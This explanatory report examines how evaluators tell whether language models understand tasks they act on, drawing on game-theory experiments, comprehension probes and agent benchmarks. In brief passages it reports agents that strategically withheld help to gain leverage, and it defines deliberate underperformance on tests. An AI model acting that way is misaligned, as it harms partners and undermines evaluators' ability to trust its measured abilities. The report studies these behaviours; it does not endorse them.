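# Language models that act sensibly on tasks they misunderstand

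## What it means to act sensibly on a misunderstood task

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and companies increasingly use these models to carry out tasks as well. When researchers test a model on a task, it sometimes does what a well-informed person would approve of but answers simple questions about the task incorrectly.

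In an invented example, a model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose between cooperating and defecting. The prompt contains the points for each combination of choices, a list of the earlier rounds and a request for the next move, but not the total number of rounds. The partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the model's previous move. The model cooperates in every round. In a separate exchange, a tester asks which pair of choices gives both players the most points, and the model wrongly answers that they do best when both defect. Each part of this example has a counterpart in published experiments.

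### The game

Both players choose at the same moment and cannot talk. The table gives the points for each combination, with the model's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Model defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested three language models with these payoffs in games of 100 rounds, and recent work such as *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) still uses them. In a single round, a player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Yet if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual cooperation also gives the largest total,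 6 points, compared with 5 when one player exploits the other and 2 when both defect. The model therefore named the outcome with the smallest total.

Cooperating can score higher than defecting when the game is repeated. Against a partner that copies the other player's last move, a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for a total of 7 after three rounds. A player who always cooperates has 9 by then, and the gap grows by 2 points with each further round. A stricter partner cooperates until the first defection and never again. If the chance of another round is always δ, steady cooperation with this partner earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting from now on earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more.

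This reason to cooperate disappears when the players know which round is last. Neither has a future to protect in that round, so both defect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the start. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, at first judged their models' cooperation by that standard, but withdrew the comparison because they had never told the models how long the game would last. When the end is unknown, cooperating as long as the partner does can be the best policy even for a player that cares only about its own points, if it gives enough weight to later rounds, as *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) also notes. So in the invented case, cooperation is the sensible choice whether the aim is the model's own score or the joint one.

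### What the moves leave open

The record of play contains only cooperative moves. A model that understood the payoffs and gave weight to its partner's points would cooperate, and a model that pursued only its own points would too if it expected retaliation for defecting. A model that had confused the payoffs might also cooperate. Another might output "Cooperate" out of something like habit, because its training text so often treats cooperation as right.

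The false answer makes the row harder to interpret. If the model acted on the payoffs it stated, a preference for the best joint result would have led it to defect, so its cooperation would count against a benevolent reading. If it did not act on them, the answer is little evidence of why it cooperated. Fontana and colleagues recognized early on that any sequence of moves in this game could be plausible, so the moves alone cannot show whether a model has understood the rules. They therefore added questions about the payoffs, the history of play and the running score.

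Fontana and colleagues found behaviour that might reflect habit. Against a partner that defected in every round, Llama2 turned to steady defection within about ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the whole history of the game, the model drifted back towards cooperation, and after round 50 it was cooperating fully even though its partner still defected every time. The researchers suspected a built-in preference for positive terms, combined with difficulty in using long prompts. The same drift would have looked like good judgement if the partner had been cooperative.

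Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested for such defaults directly. In their game, six players hold 40 units each and contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a stated probability. When that probability is zero, contributing helps nobody, but four of the five models still contributed at about their usual level. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20 units per player at both zero and high risk, which is exactly each player's fair share of the 120-unit target. Adding a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered cut its zero-risk contribution to 1.4 units. Someone who had watched only the high-risk games would have had no reason to suspect that the model was contributing by default. Huynh and colleagues conclude that a cooperative action need not reflect either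 a stable preference for cooperation or an understanding of its consequences.

Another, more mundane possibility is that the model never chose the recorded move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that 78% of the moves recorded for one model, Kimi K2, were empty replies that their software had silently entered as defections.

### The terms

Tests like these are behavioural evaluations, in which evaluators draw conclusions about a model from its outputs in set situations, without inspecting its inner workings. Many now concern agents, which are language models connected to software that turns their outputs into actions, such as a move in a game or a change to a file, and feeds back the results. Evaluators often hope to learn about alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. Fontana and colleagues, for instance, took the cooperativeness of Llama2 and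 GPT-3.5 as a sign of favourable alignment with positive values.

That inference goes from a model's moves to its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, as distinct from its capability, which is what it can do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more of a capability consistently helps performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can hurt it. One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, $15, and a model that is too cautious or too reckless will miss it. But a model that cannot work out the averages may also miss it, and its choice would then look like risk-seeking or risk aversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that many tests of propensity mix in capability in this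 way, so they made their own questions easy.

The cooperating model poses the same problem. It clearly has a propensity to output "Cooperate", but it may not have a propensity to benefit its partner. Because the model has confused the outcomes of its choice, we can't tell from that choice which outcome it prefers.

Task understanding here means getting right the facts, rules and stakes of a task that the right action depends on. This definition does not require a theory of machine minds. A comprehension probe is a question or test with a known answer that checks for task understanding, though its results can mislead. Sensible behaviour is output or action that an informed observer would judge appropriate to the task, whatever produced it.

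A model may understand some aspects of a task but not others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports an audit of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a game about a race to develop AI. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up single-round payoffs without error. However, it reconstructed the current state of the game correctly in only 37.0% of cases and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 16.7%. Someone who had asked only about the rules would have concluded that the model understood the game, even though it mostly lacked the understanding needed for a move that depends on who is ahead.

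### Four combinations

A model's understanding and its action can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) built a large benchmark on this idea in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They took moments from simulated households, text games, customer service and coding work, then asked each model for the next action and for facts about the same moment, with every question answered separately. A paired test is any test with this design. The table applies the four combinations to the prisoner's dilemma, with the partner that copies the last move.

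| | Acted sensibly | Did not act sensibly |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | Gives the payoffs correctly and cooperates | Gives the payoffs correctly, defects throughout and ends with fewer points |
| Not understood | Answers that mutual defection pays both players most, and cooperates | Answers that mutual defection pays both players most, and defects |

How often each combination occurs depends heavily on the model. GPT-6.1, the strongest system that Li and colleagues tested, got every probed fact right and chose a right action in 84.4% of 19,663 cases. It got the facts right but the action wrong in 9.9%, at least one fact wrong but the action right in 4.0%, and both wrong in 1.7%. Kev-9B, a much smaller model built for fast decisions, got at least one fact wrong but chose a right action in 21.0% of cases.

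Designers want models to understand a task and act sensibly on it, and many models at least understand simple games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presented a prisoner's dilemma as an investment game and quizzed its models on the rules and set-up beforehand. Every model scored 100%.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that understood their task but acted badly. Helping one another was always the better choice in their setting, yet some agents withheld help. Their private reasoning contained explicit plans to withhold and to bargain, and OpenAI's o3 alone used terms such as "leverage" 373 times. Written reasoning does not always reveal what drove a choice, but this pattern was consistent across runs and suggests that confusion was not the cause.

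When a model misunderstands a task and acts badly, the misunderstanding usually explains the bad action. For example, an agent might miss that its last action failed and carry on as if it had worked. An evaluator may wrongly infer bad intent from the bad action. A model that has the payoffs of a game backwards and defects may be choosing what it believes is best for both players.

This report is mainly about the remaining combination, in which a model misunderstands a task but acts sensibly on it. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the centipede game, where two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot, or to pass. One comprehension question asked how many points the second player gets if that player passes at the second step and the first player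 then ends the game. The answer, 30, is in the prompt's list of payoffs. GPT-5.4-Mini failed this question almost every time, and its chance of passing the whole test was below 23%. Yet after the researchers gave it the social preferences of real participants to act on, its play was the closest of all eight models to human play in the version of the game that ends in an even split. However, resemblance to people is only one standard of sensible play, and the overall test score multiplies the success rates of the separate questions, so repeated failure on one question is enough to make it low.

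### Cases that look similar

A lucky guess can also produce the right action without understanding, but repeated guesses are unlikely to keep being right. A player who tossed a coin each round would cooperate ten times in a row about once in a thousand games. Sensible behaviour on a misunderstood task can be far more consistent, as the near-constant contributions of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were, and luck does not explain that consistency. The cause may be a default that happens to suit the situation, which an evaluator can test by changing the situation so that the default no longer fits.

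Language models are known for fluent false statements, often called hallucinations. The claim that mutual defection gives both players their highest payoff is one of these, but it matters here only because the model also acted well on the task it misdescribed. Deliberate underperformance, in which a model fails questions it could have answered, is different because the model understands the questions but withholds the correct answers.

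The reverse case, in which a model understands a task but acts badly, has drawn more research, partly under the name "knowing-doing gap". For the six most accurate systems that Li and colleagues tested, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came with every probed fact right. The two gaps call for different responses because only the knowing-doing gap involves a bad decision to find and correct. When a model lacks the facts but chooses well, nothing has visibly gone wrong, and an evaluator who looks only at actions will record a success. This raises the questions of what such a success shows about the model, whether the behaviour counts as aligned, and what an evaluator who discovers the misunderstanding should do about it.

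## What a comprehension probe can and cannot show

An evaluator can only find out whether a model understood a task by asking it something or measuring something, and the result can be wrong in two ways. A model that did not understand the task may pass the probe (a false pass), and a model that did understand it may fail (a false failure). Any claim that a model acted sensibly on a task it misunderstood rests on a failed probe, so a false failure would undermine the claim. False passes hide real cases of misunderstanding because they make a habitual action look like an informed one.

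### Kinds of probe

The table gives an example of each common kind of probe for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Kind of probe | Example |
|---|---|
| Question on the rules | How many points does each player get if both defect? |
| Question on the current state | What did the partner do in the last round? |
| Applying a concept | Which of these four new payoff tables is a prisoner's dilemma? |
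| Changing one fact | Swap the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, then ask again which pays both players more |
| Asking for an explanation | Why did you cooperate? |
| Reading the probabilities of answers | After "Both players do better when both", is "cooperate" or "defect" the more probable next word? |
| Reading internal activity | Can a classifier work out who is ahead from the numbers inside the network? |

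Questions about the rules and the current state are the simplest to score, because the answers can be checked against the prompt or the software that runs the task. For their benchmark of agent decisions, Li and colleagues asked whether the last action had succeeded, where the agent was, what it was holding and which parts of the job it had finished. They also asked whether the rules permitted a given action, and which earlier observation established a fact. But a model can sometimes answer such questions just by repeating a line of the prompt.

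Repeating the prompt does not help when the model has to apply a concept to a new case. Evaluators can also change one fact in the prompt and check whether the answer changes with it. A model that has memorized the usual payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma will give the usual answer even after two of the payoffs are swapped. Li and colleagues used edits to test actions as well as answers. In a simulated household, for example, they changed which container an object had been seen in, which should change the agent's next step, and made other edits that should not change it. The same edit can change a model's answers without changing its actions. Four models answered every question about edited customer-service records correctly, yet changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the cases that called for it.

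Asking a model to explain its choice gets the fullest reply, but the explanation may not accurately reflect what drove the choice, so Li and colleagues decided not to rely on explanations. A related method is to question a model about its own work. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house, including a passage about years of sketching designs, and then answered that the story mentioned only one sketched design. The researchers assumed without testing that people could answer such questions about their own writing.

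Researchers can also test comprehension without relying on the model's reply. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so anyone with access to these probabilities can compare a right answer with a wrong one without asking the model to choose. Researchers can also record the numbers that the network computes while it processes the task, and train a small classifier to predict a fact from them. If the classifier succeeds, the network contained information about that fact, but may not have used it to choose its action. Both methods require access that companies often do not give to outsiders.

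### Why a model can pass without understanding

Teachers trust exams to test their students, even though an exam covers only a tiny part of a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains formally why such a small sample works for people and when it fails for language models.

Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones, and L the set that language models might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of test strings from X that no person with a mistaken interpretation can label entirely correctly. In symbols, if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x)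 for every x in S, then f = f*.

Exams work because people misunderstand things in a small number of structured ways, so a few well-chosen questions catch nearly everyone who is confused. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. All of this person's haikus will be wrong in the same way. The table compares this person with an invented model.

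| | Definition: "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation f* | 1 | 0 |
| The mistaken person | 0 | 1 |
| The model | 1 | 1 |

If this were the only mistake people made about haikus, the definition alone would be a keystone, since anyone who accepted the definition would also reject the poem. The model accepts both, so it passes the keystone without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. They conclude that keystones are a valid test for language models if L = H, which means that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. It is enough that L contains nothing outside H, which means that models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. Under either condition, whether a test is valid depends partly on who takes it, so an exam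 that is valid for students can be invalid for a model even if it is well worded.

To see whether models pass this way, the researchers compared how well models define a concept with how well they use it. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All seven came out in 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Their definitions were right 94.2% of the time.

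When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three further tasks: classifying examples as genuine or not, generating an example that met set constraints, and editing an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out", but when asked separately, it recognized that the two words do not rhyme. Across all models, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing.

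The classification figure of 0.55 means that models got about 27.5% of the examples wrong, not 55%. Each example called for a yes or a no, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1 and perfect performance 0. They did not double the figures for generating and editing, so models did fail about 40% of those tasks. In the conference version, they give the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' individual rates are the same in both versions and average 0.55.

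The failures might have come from a mistaken but consistent idea of each concept. To check, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether that output was an example. After the same doubling, the average inconsistency was 0.22, so models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A consistent misreading of the concepts therefore cannot explain all of the errors.

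*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this work and points out that students also memorize definitions they cannot apply. It says the researchers did not measure how often people who define a concept correctly go on to misuse it, and that they offer no way to prove that a given question is a keystone. The post also objects that doubling inflates the numbers, but it mistakenly halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled.

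The lack of a human baseline weakens the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples of errors that, in their judgement, someone who understood the concept would not make. But evaluators don't need the comparison with people. For comprehension probes, the important finding is that a correct definition was weak evidence of correct use, and the criticisms leave that finding in place. When the researchers also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly.

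### Later results on newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the same idea to newer systems, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used ARC, a well-known set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. They added five tests of the same rule. The model had to write a program for it, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

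The models solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five added tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models passed all five 7 to 19 percentage points more often than such a calculation predicts, because a puzzle that is easy in one format tends to be easy in the others. The drop by itself is therefore poor evidence that the models' understanding was inconsistent.

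Better evidence comes from cases where a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's own examples but then gave a wrong answer in another test. Only 21% of these wrong answers agreed with the model's program. A low figure is expected, since a correct program will contradict a wrong answer almost by definition. Still, it means that in most of these cases the model had produced the right rule in one format and departed from it in another, rather than applying a wrong rule consistently.

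Beger and colleagues also found that a model can pass once and fail on a retest. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave it ten fresh sets of questions about each. It failed at least one set on 15 of the 20. For the same number of questions, varying the format exposed failures in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when a single format was repeated. An evaluator who has five probes for a rule will probably learn more from testing five different uses of it than from asking one question five times, though this comparison covered only one model and 20 puzzles.

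A pass is also weaker evidence of comprehension when the wrong options are easy to rule out. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A model can also pass by guessing. In one of the tests by Beger and colleagues, the model had to judge five pairs of grids correctly to pass. On a set of 50 newly made puzzles, a system that always answered "invalid" would have passed 16% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19%.

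### Why a model can fail despite understanding

Sometimes the answer key is at fault. A few example grids can fit more than one rule, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge, so a model may accept or reject a pair for a good reason and still be marked wrong. Li and colleagues found a clearer error in their own benchmark. Several pieces of furniture in the simulated household could share one location, and for 303 records the answer key named a different piece from the one in the text. The strong models they checked named the piece in the text 98% to 99% of the time and were marked wrong for it.

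Researchers have argued for longer about whether language models can follow simple sentences. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) gave seven models and 400 people short texts with questions. In one text, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary". The question was, "In this context, did Mary deceive Lucy?" The correct answer is yes. The researchers asked the models each question several times, allowing either a one-word answer or a reply of any length.

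As a group, the models did no better than chance, but their accuracy varied widely. ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time, and Llama2 and Falcon were right 66% of the time. The models also changed their answers more often than people did when the question was repeated. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of human understanding of language.

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, disputed this with the same questions and a preregistered experiment, one whose plan they had fixed in advance. They suspected that people in the original study had done well, at about 90%, because they could look back at the text. Half of their 120 participants saw the text and the question together, and the other half could not reread the text once the question appeared. Accuracy was 85.2% with rereading and 73.0% without.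 Falcon scored 76% and GPT-4 81% on the one-word questions. A newer model, which the paper calls both o1 and o1-mini, got every question right.

It is debatable which human figure is the fair comparison. Goldberg and colleagues consider reading without looking back the more natural test of comprehension. But a language model has the whole text available while it answers, so it is closer to a person who may reread, and by that standard GPT-4 was still slightly behind. The newer model's perfect score makes the ranking less important today, but the evidence that the original study misclassified some answers as failures of understanding is still useful.

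Some of the questions had debatable answers. One text in the original study has Steve hugging Molly and Donna being kissed by Molly, and then asks whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, but Dentella and colleagues themselves accept that a reader might assume kissing is mutual and say yes. According to Goldberg and colleagues, 40% of the texts asked about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. People and the weakest models made more errors on these items. The words "in this context" encourage readers to use the kind of everyday expectation that the scoring penalized.

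Goldberg and colleagues also had two people recheck the models' longer replies, and they judged that the original study had scored 25% of them ungenerously or incorrectly. For example, one Llama-2 reply that gave the expected "No" with a muddled explanation had been counted as an error. Goldberg and colleagues then measured the probabilities that Llama-2 assigned to the right and wrong answers. The right answer was more probable on every item, even though the model's replies had often been wrong.

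### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a model's replies can do worse than its probabilities because a question about language tests two things. The model must have the relevant knowledge and be able to report the result of applying it to the sentence in the prompt.

One example begins "The keys to the cabinet". The next verb should be "are", because its subject is "keys", although the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher can feed these words to the model and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The researcher can also present the same words as the start of a sentence and ask, "What word is most likely to come next?" A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

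Hu and Levy compared asking with measuring on six models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 families. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, judging which of two words was more plausible ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview"), and judging which of two sentences was grammatical. The two methods gave different results, and measuring generally did about as well as asking or better. Their results agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a question of this kind is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

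The models in that study are old, and later evidence is less favourable to probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on implied meaning, such as the step from "some" to "not all". The two methods still often disagreed, but neither was consistently more accurate. Probabilities are best treated as another probe with its own errors. If they favour the right answer but the model's reply is wrong, the evaluator has reason to suspect a false failure and should ask in other ways before deciding that the model did not understand.

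These findings are limited to knowledge of language, whereas most questions about a task concern facts such as who is ahead or which action the rules forbid. Hu and Levy's general point still applies, because answering any question requires the model to report the information as well as have it. How often the reporting fails will differ from task to task.

### Whether the probes cover the decision

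A set of probes can have perfect answer keys and still miss something that the right action depends on. Li and colleagues devised a test for this which looks only at the task and does not involve a model. Write G(s) for the set of right actions in a situation s. Keep the goal and the rules fixed, and let S be a group of situations in which the correct answers to all the probes are the same. The probes are sufficient for this group if at least one action belongs to every G(s):

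⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S.

If no such action exists, a model could answer every probe correctly and those answers would still not determine what it should do.

Suppose an agent has to send a contract today and can use email, a courier or a fax. Its log shows that exactly one of the three is out of service. An evaluator asks when the contract is due and how many channels are working. The correct answers are "today" and "two" whichever channel has failed, so the three situations in the table belong to the same group.

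| Out of service | Right actions |
|---|---|
| Email | Courier, fax |
| Courier | Email, fax |
| Fax | Email, courier |

No action appears in all three rows, so the two questions are not sufficient. Any two rows share an action, so an evaluator who compared the rows two at a time would miss this. Li and colleagues warn about this mistake and require checking the whole group.

Adding the question "Which channel is out of service?" makes the probe set sufficient. The answer is different in every row, so each situation now forms its own group, and each group has two right actions. A sufficient probe set doesn't have to single out one action, as long as the correct answers always leave at least one that is safe to choose.

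In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, questions about payoffs alone can't show whether a model knows when to cooperate. If the aim is to maximize its own total over many rounds, the model should cooperate with a partner that copies its last move and defect against one that always defects. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but a question about how the partner will respond distinguishes them.

In a small artificial environment, researchers can list every situation and run the check completely. Li and colleagues did so for a set of states they generated for the purpose, in which an ordered list of four rules determines the action and each rule depends on one fact. They confirmed that every combination of the four facts left exactly one right action. Real tasks have too many situations to list, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Anything the probes leave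 out, such as which tools the agent has, must either stay fixed or get its own question. Passing the check also does not show that the model used the facts it reported.

### What a failed probe licenses

The sufficiency test is designed for models that answer every probe correctly. A model that answers a probe wrongly but still acts correctly raises a different problem. In the contract example, suppose that email is out of service but the model answers that the fax is. If it then sends the contract by courier, its mistake did not affect whether the action was right, because the courier is a right choice whether email or the fax is out of service.

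If the model instead sends the contract by fax, the action is still right, but it conflicts with the model's own answer, which would have led it to avoid the fax. The model may have chosen the fax out of habit. Or it may have learned from the log that the fax was working, but the separate question didn't bring this out, in which case the probe result was a false failure. The evaluator can try to distinguish these cases by changing the log so that the fax really is out of service. A model that chose by habit would tend to keep using the fax, whereas one that had used the log should switch to another method.

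Without a follow-up of this kind, a failed probe shows only that the model answered one question about the task wrongly. Li and colleagues note that a wrong answer paired with a right action does not establish that the model took a shortcut, or that the fact it got wrong mattered to what it did. Their results also count a question as wrong when the input was too long for the system to process, so some of their failed probes reflect a technical limit.

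## Experiments in which models act correctly without understanding the task

Evaluators have two main ways to catch a model that acts well on a task it misunderstands. They can run a paired test, or remove information the task requires and check whether the model still succeeds. Researchers have found cases with both methods, but how often depends heavily on the model. The strongest systems now answer most factual questions about their tasks correctly, so much of the clearest evidence comes from small, fast or older models.

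### Right actions after misread facts

Li and colleagues ran the largest paired test, giving eighteen systems the same 19,663 situations. Seventeen are fast systems that pick an action from a supplied list without writing out any reasoning, most of them in a fraction of a second. The other, GPT-6.1, reasons before it answers and typically takes about two seconds.

The six most accurate systems, which include GPT-6.1, chose the right action in 62% to 70% of the situations where they got at least one probed fact wrong. Random guessing would do far worse. For example, one household situation offered 31 possible actions, so if only one were right, a random choice would find it about 3% of the time.

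The same six systems still acted correctly more often when they got every fact right. They did so 79% to 90% of the time, 11 to 19 percentage points more than when they misread something. Some of that difference may arise because situations that are hard to read are also hard to act in, so it does not measure how much harm misreading does.

The table compares GPT-6.1 with four of the fast systems. JEV is a commercial model built for quick decisions, and the other three run on models that anyone can download.

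| System | At least one fact wrong | At least one fact wrong, but action right | Share of misread situations with a right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 5.7% | 4.0% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.2% | 7.6% | 68% |
| JEV | 16.7% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0% | 16.8% | 47% |
| Kev-9B | 40.0% | 21.0% | 53% |

GPT-6.1 acts correctly on a misread situation in fewer cases than Kev-9B because it seldom misreads anything. When it does, it is more likely than Kev-9B to act correctly anyway. An evaluator therefore has fewer such cases to find in a stronger model, but each one is harder to notice from the action alone.

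The 4.0% for GPT-6.1 is probably too high. It amounts to about 790 situations, which may include the 303 records whose answer key lists the wrong piece of furniture. If GPT-6.1 read and acted correctly on all 303, its true figure would be about 2.5%. It also gave no usable answer to at least one question in 0.8% of situations, which counts as an error.

A coding experiment shows how scoring only a model's actions can hide its misreading of a task. Li and colleagues combined two real edits to the same software project, ran the project's tests, and asked models which edit had broken a particular check, whether the evidence shown was current or out of date, and what to do next. JEV and Gemma-4-31B both chose the right next step in all 300 situations, but JEV answered only 85.2% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 97.1% for Gemma.

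Kev-9B is a more extreme case. Li and colleagues changed the usual rules of a text-based cooking game and stated the new ones in the prompt. Kev-9B chose an action that fitted the new rules in 83.0% of situations, but it never answered all the questions about those rules correctly. A single wrong answer fails the whole set, so Kev-9B may still have been right about the one rule that mattered at each step.

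GPT-6.1's most striking mismatch between actions and answers is weak evidence of confusion. In 644 household situations, Li and colleagues asked what the agent's next sub-goal should be, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance. GPT-6.1 chose a right action in 95.3% of these situations but named the expected sub-goal in only 35.2%. So in at least 60% of situations, it acted correctly but gave a "wrong" answer. The most likely explanation is that GPT-6.1 divides the job into steps differently from the answer key. A question about a plan can have several good answers, so failing it is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than failing a question about where an object is.

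Whether misreading a fact changes a model's actions also depends on the environment. Li and colleagues deleted the record of earlier steps and asked the models for the next action again. In a simple grid world, where the current view is mostly enough to choose an action, JEV's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 70.1% and Gemma's rose from 75.5% to 79.9%. In household tasks that depend on remembering where an object was, JEV's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 13.7%. A model that had misunderstood every earlier step could therefore still look competent in the grid world.

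When a misreading led to a wrong action, the error was often more serious than one made after a correct reading. Li and colleagues calculated how serious the errors were in three simulated environments, using the fourteen fast systems that chose correctly more than half the time. In the grid world, 58% of wrong actions after a misread fact set the system back two or more steps, compared with 44% of those after a correct reading. In the cooking game, 20% of wrong actions after a misread fact made the job impossible to finish, compared with 6% otherwise. In the household tasks, however, errors after a misreading were slightly less serious. A system can therefore have a good success rate on situations it misreads and still make a few serious errors.

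Li and colleagues emphasize the opposite pattern, the knowing-doing gap, in which a model reads the task correctly but acts wrongly. This gap accounted for more of the wrong actions in stronger models, with shares of 49% for Kev-9B, 81% for Gemma and 85% for GPT-6.1. On this evidence, misreadings decline faster than bad choices as models improve.

That 85% also needs correcting, because the answer key did not list every good action. Li and colleagues worked out the best possible routes and found that many of GPT-6.1's supposed errors after correct reading were optimal, including 34% in the household, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. In the artificial situations where the probes covered all four facts needed to determine the right action, the mistakes of GPT-6.1, the strongest model, were mostly misreadings. It had all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, whereas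 JEV had them right in nearly all of its errors.

These results all concern single decisions taken from recorded runs. They do not show whether an agent that misread a fact but acted well would later notice its mistake or base further decisions on it.

### Judging whether a tool is needed

A good agent uses tools, such as a search engine or a weather service, when, and only when, it needs them. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested whether models can judge when they need a tool and scored that judgement separately from what the models did.

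Of their 1,076 tasks, 310 require tools throughout, 398 require none, such as translating or summarizing a text, and 368 mix the two. A mixed task might ask for the capital of France and today's weather there, and only the weather requires a tool. The researchers tested each model's judgement by having it list the tools it would need without starting the task. They tested its actions by letting it do the task normally and recording the tools it used.

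Both scores measure the overlap between the model's set of tools X and the correct set T:

J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|.

If a task needs only the weather service and the model also uses a search engine, one of the two tools is in both sets, so the score is one half. On a task that needs no tools, the model scores 1 if it chooses none and 0 if it chooses any, so its average is the percentage of these tasks it got right. The table gives results for the 398 tasks that need no tools.

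| Model | Judged correctly | Acted correctly | Judged wrongly but acted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-instruct | 8.0% | 45.5% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4% | 52.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 32.7% | 10.1% |

Qwen3-235B-instruct and GPT-4.1, which answer without a separate reasoning stage, often did not use tools on tasks for which they had just said tools were necessary. GPT-5, which reasons first, usually recognized that it needed no tool but used one anyway on more than a third of the tasks. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse on both scores. All four models are older than GPT-6.1.

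Qwen judged correctly 98.7% of the time on tasks that require tools and 8.0% of the time on tasks that don't. A model that always lists some tools when asked which ones it needs would produce much the same pattern, so Qwen's 8.0% may reflect a tendency to name tools regardless of the task.

Qwen may also avoid tools out of habit. On 43.9% of the tasks that required tools, it judged correctly which ones it needed but did not act accordingly, and Li, Yue and colleagues report that the main failure on such tasks was using too few. A model that rarely calls tools will look sensible on tasks that need none. So Qwen may have had one default for answering the question and another for acting that happened to suit these 398 tasks.

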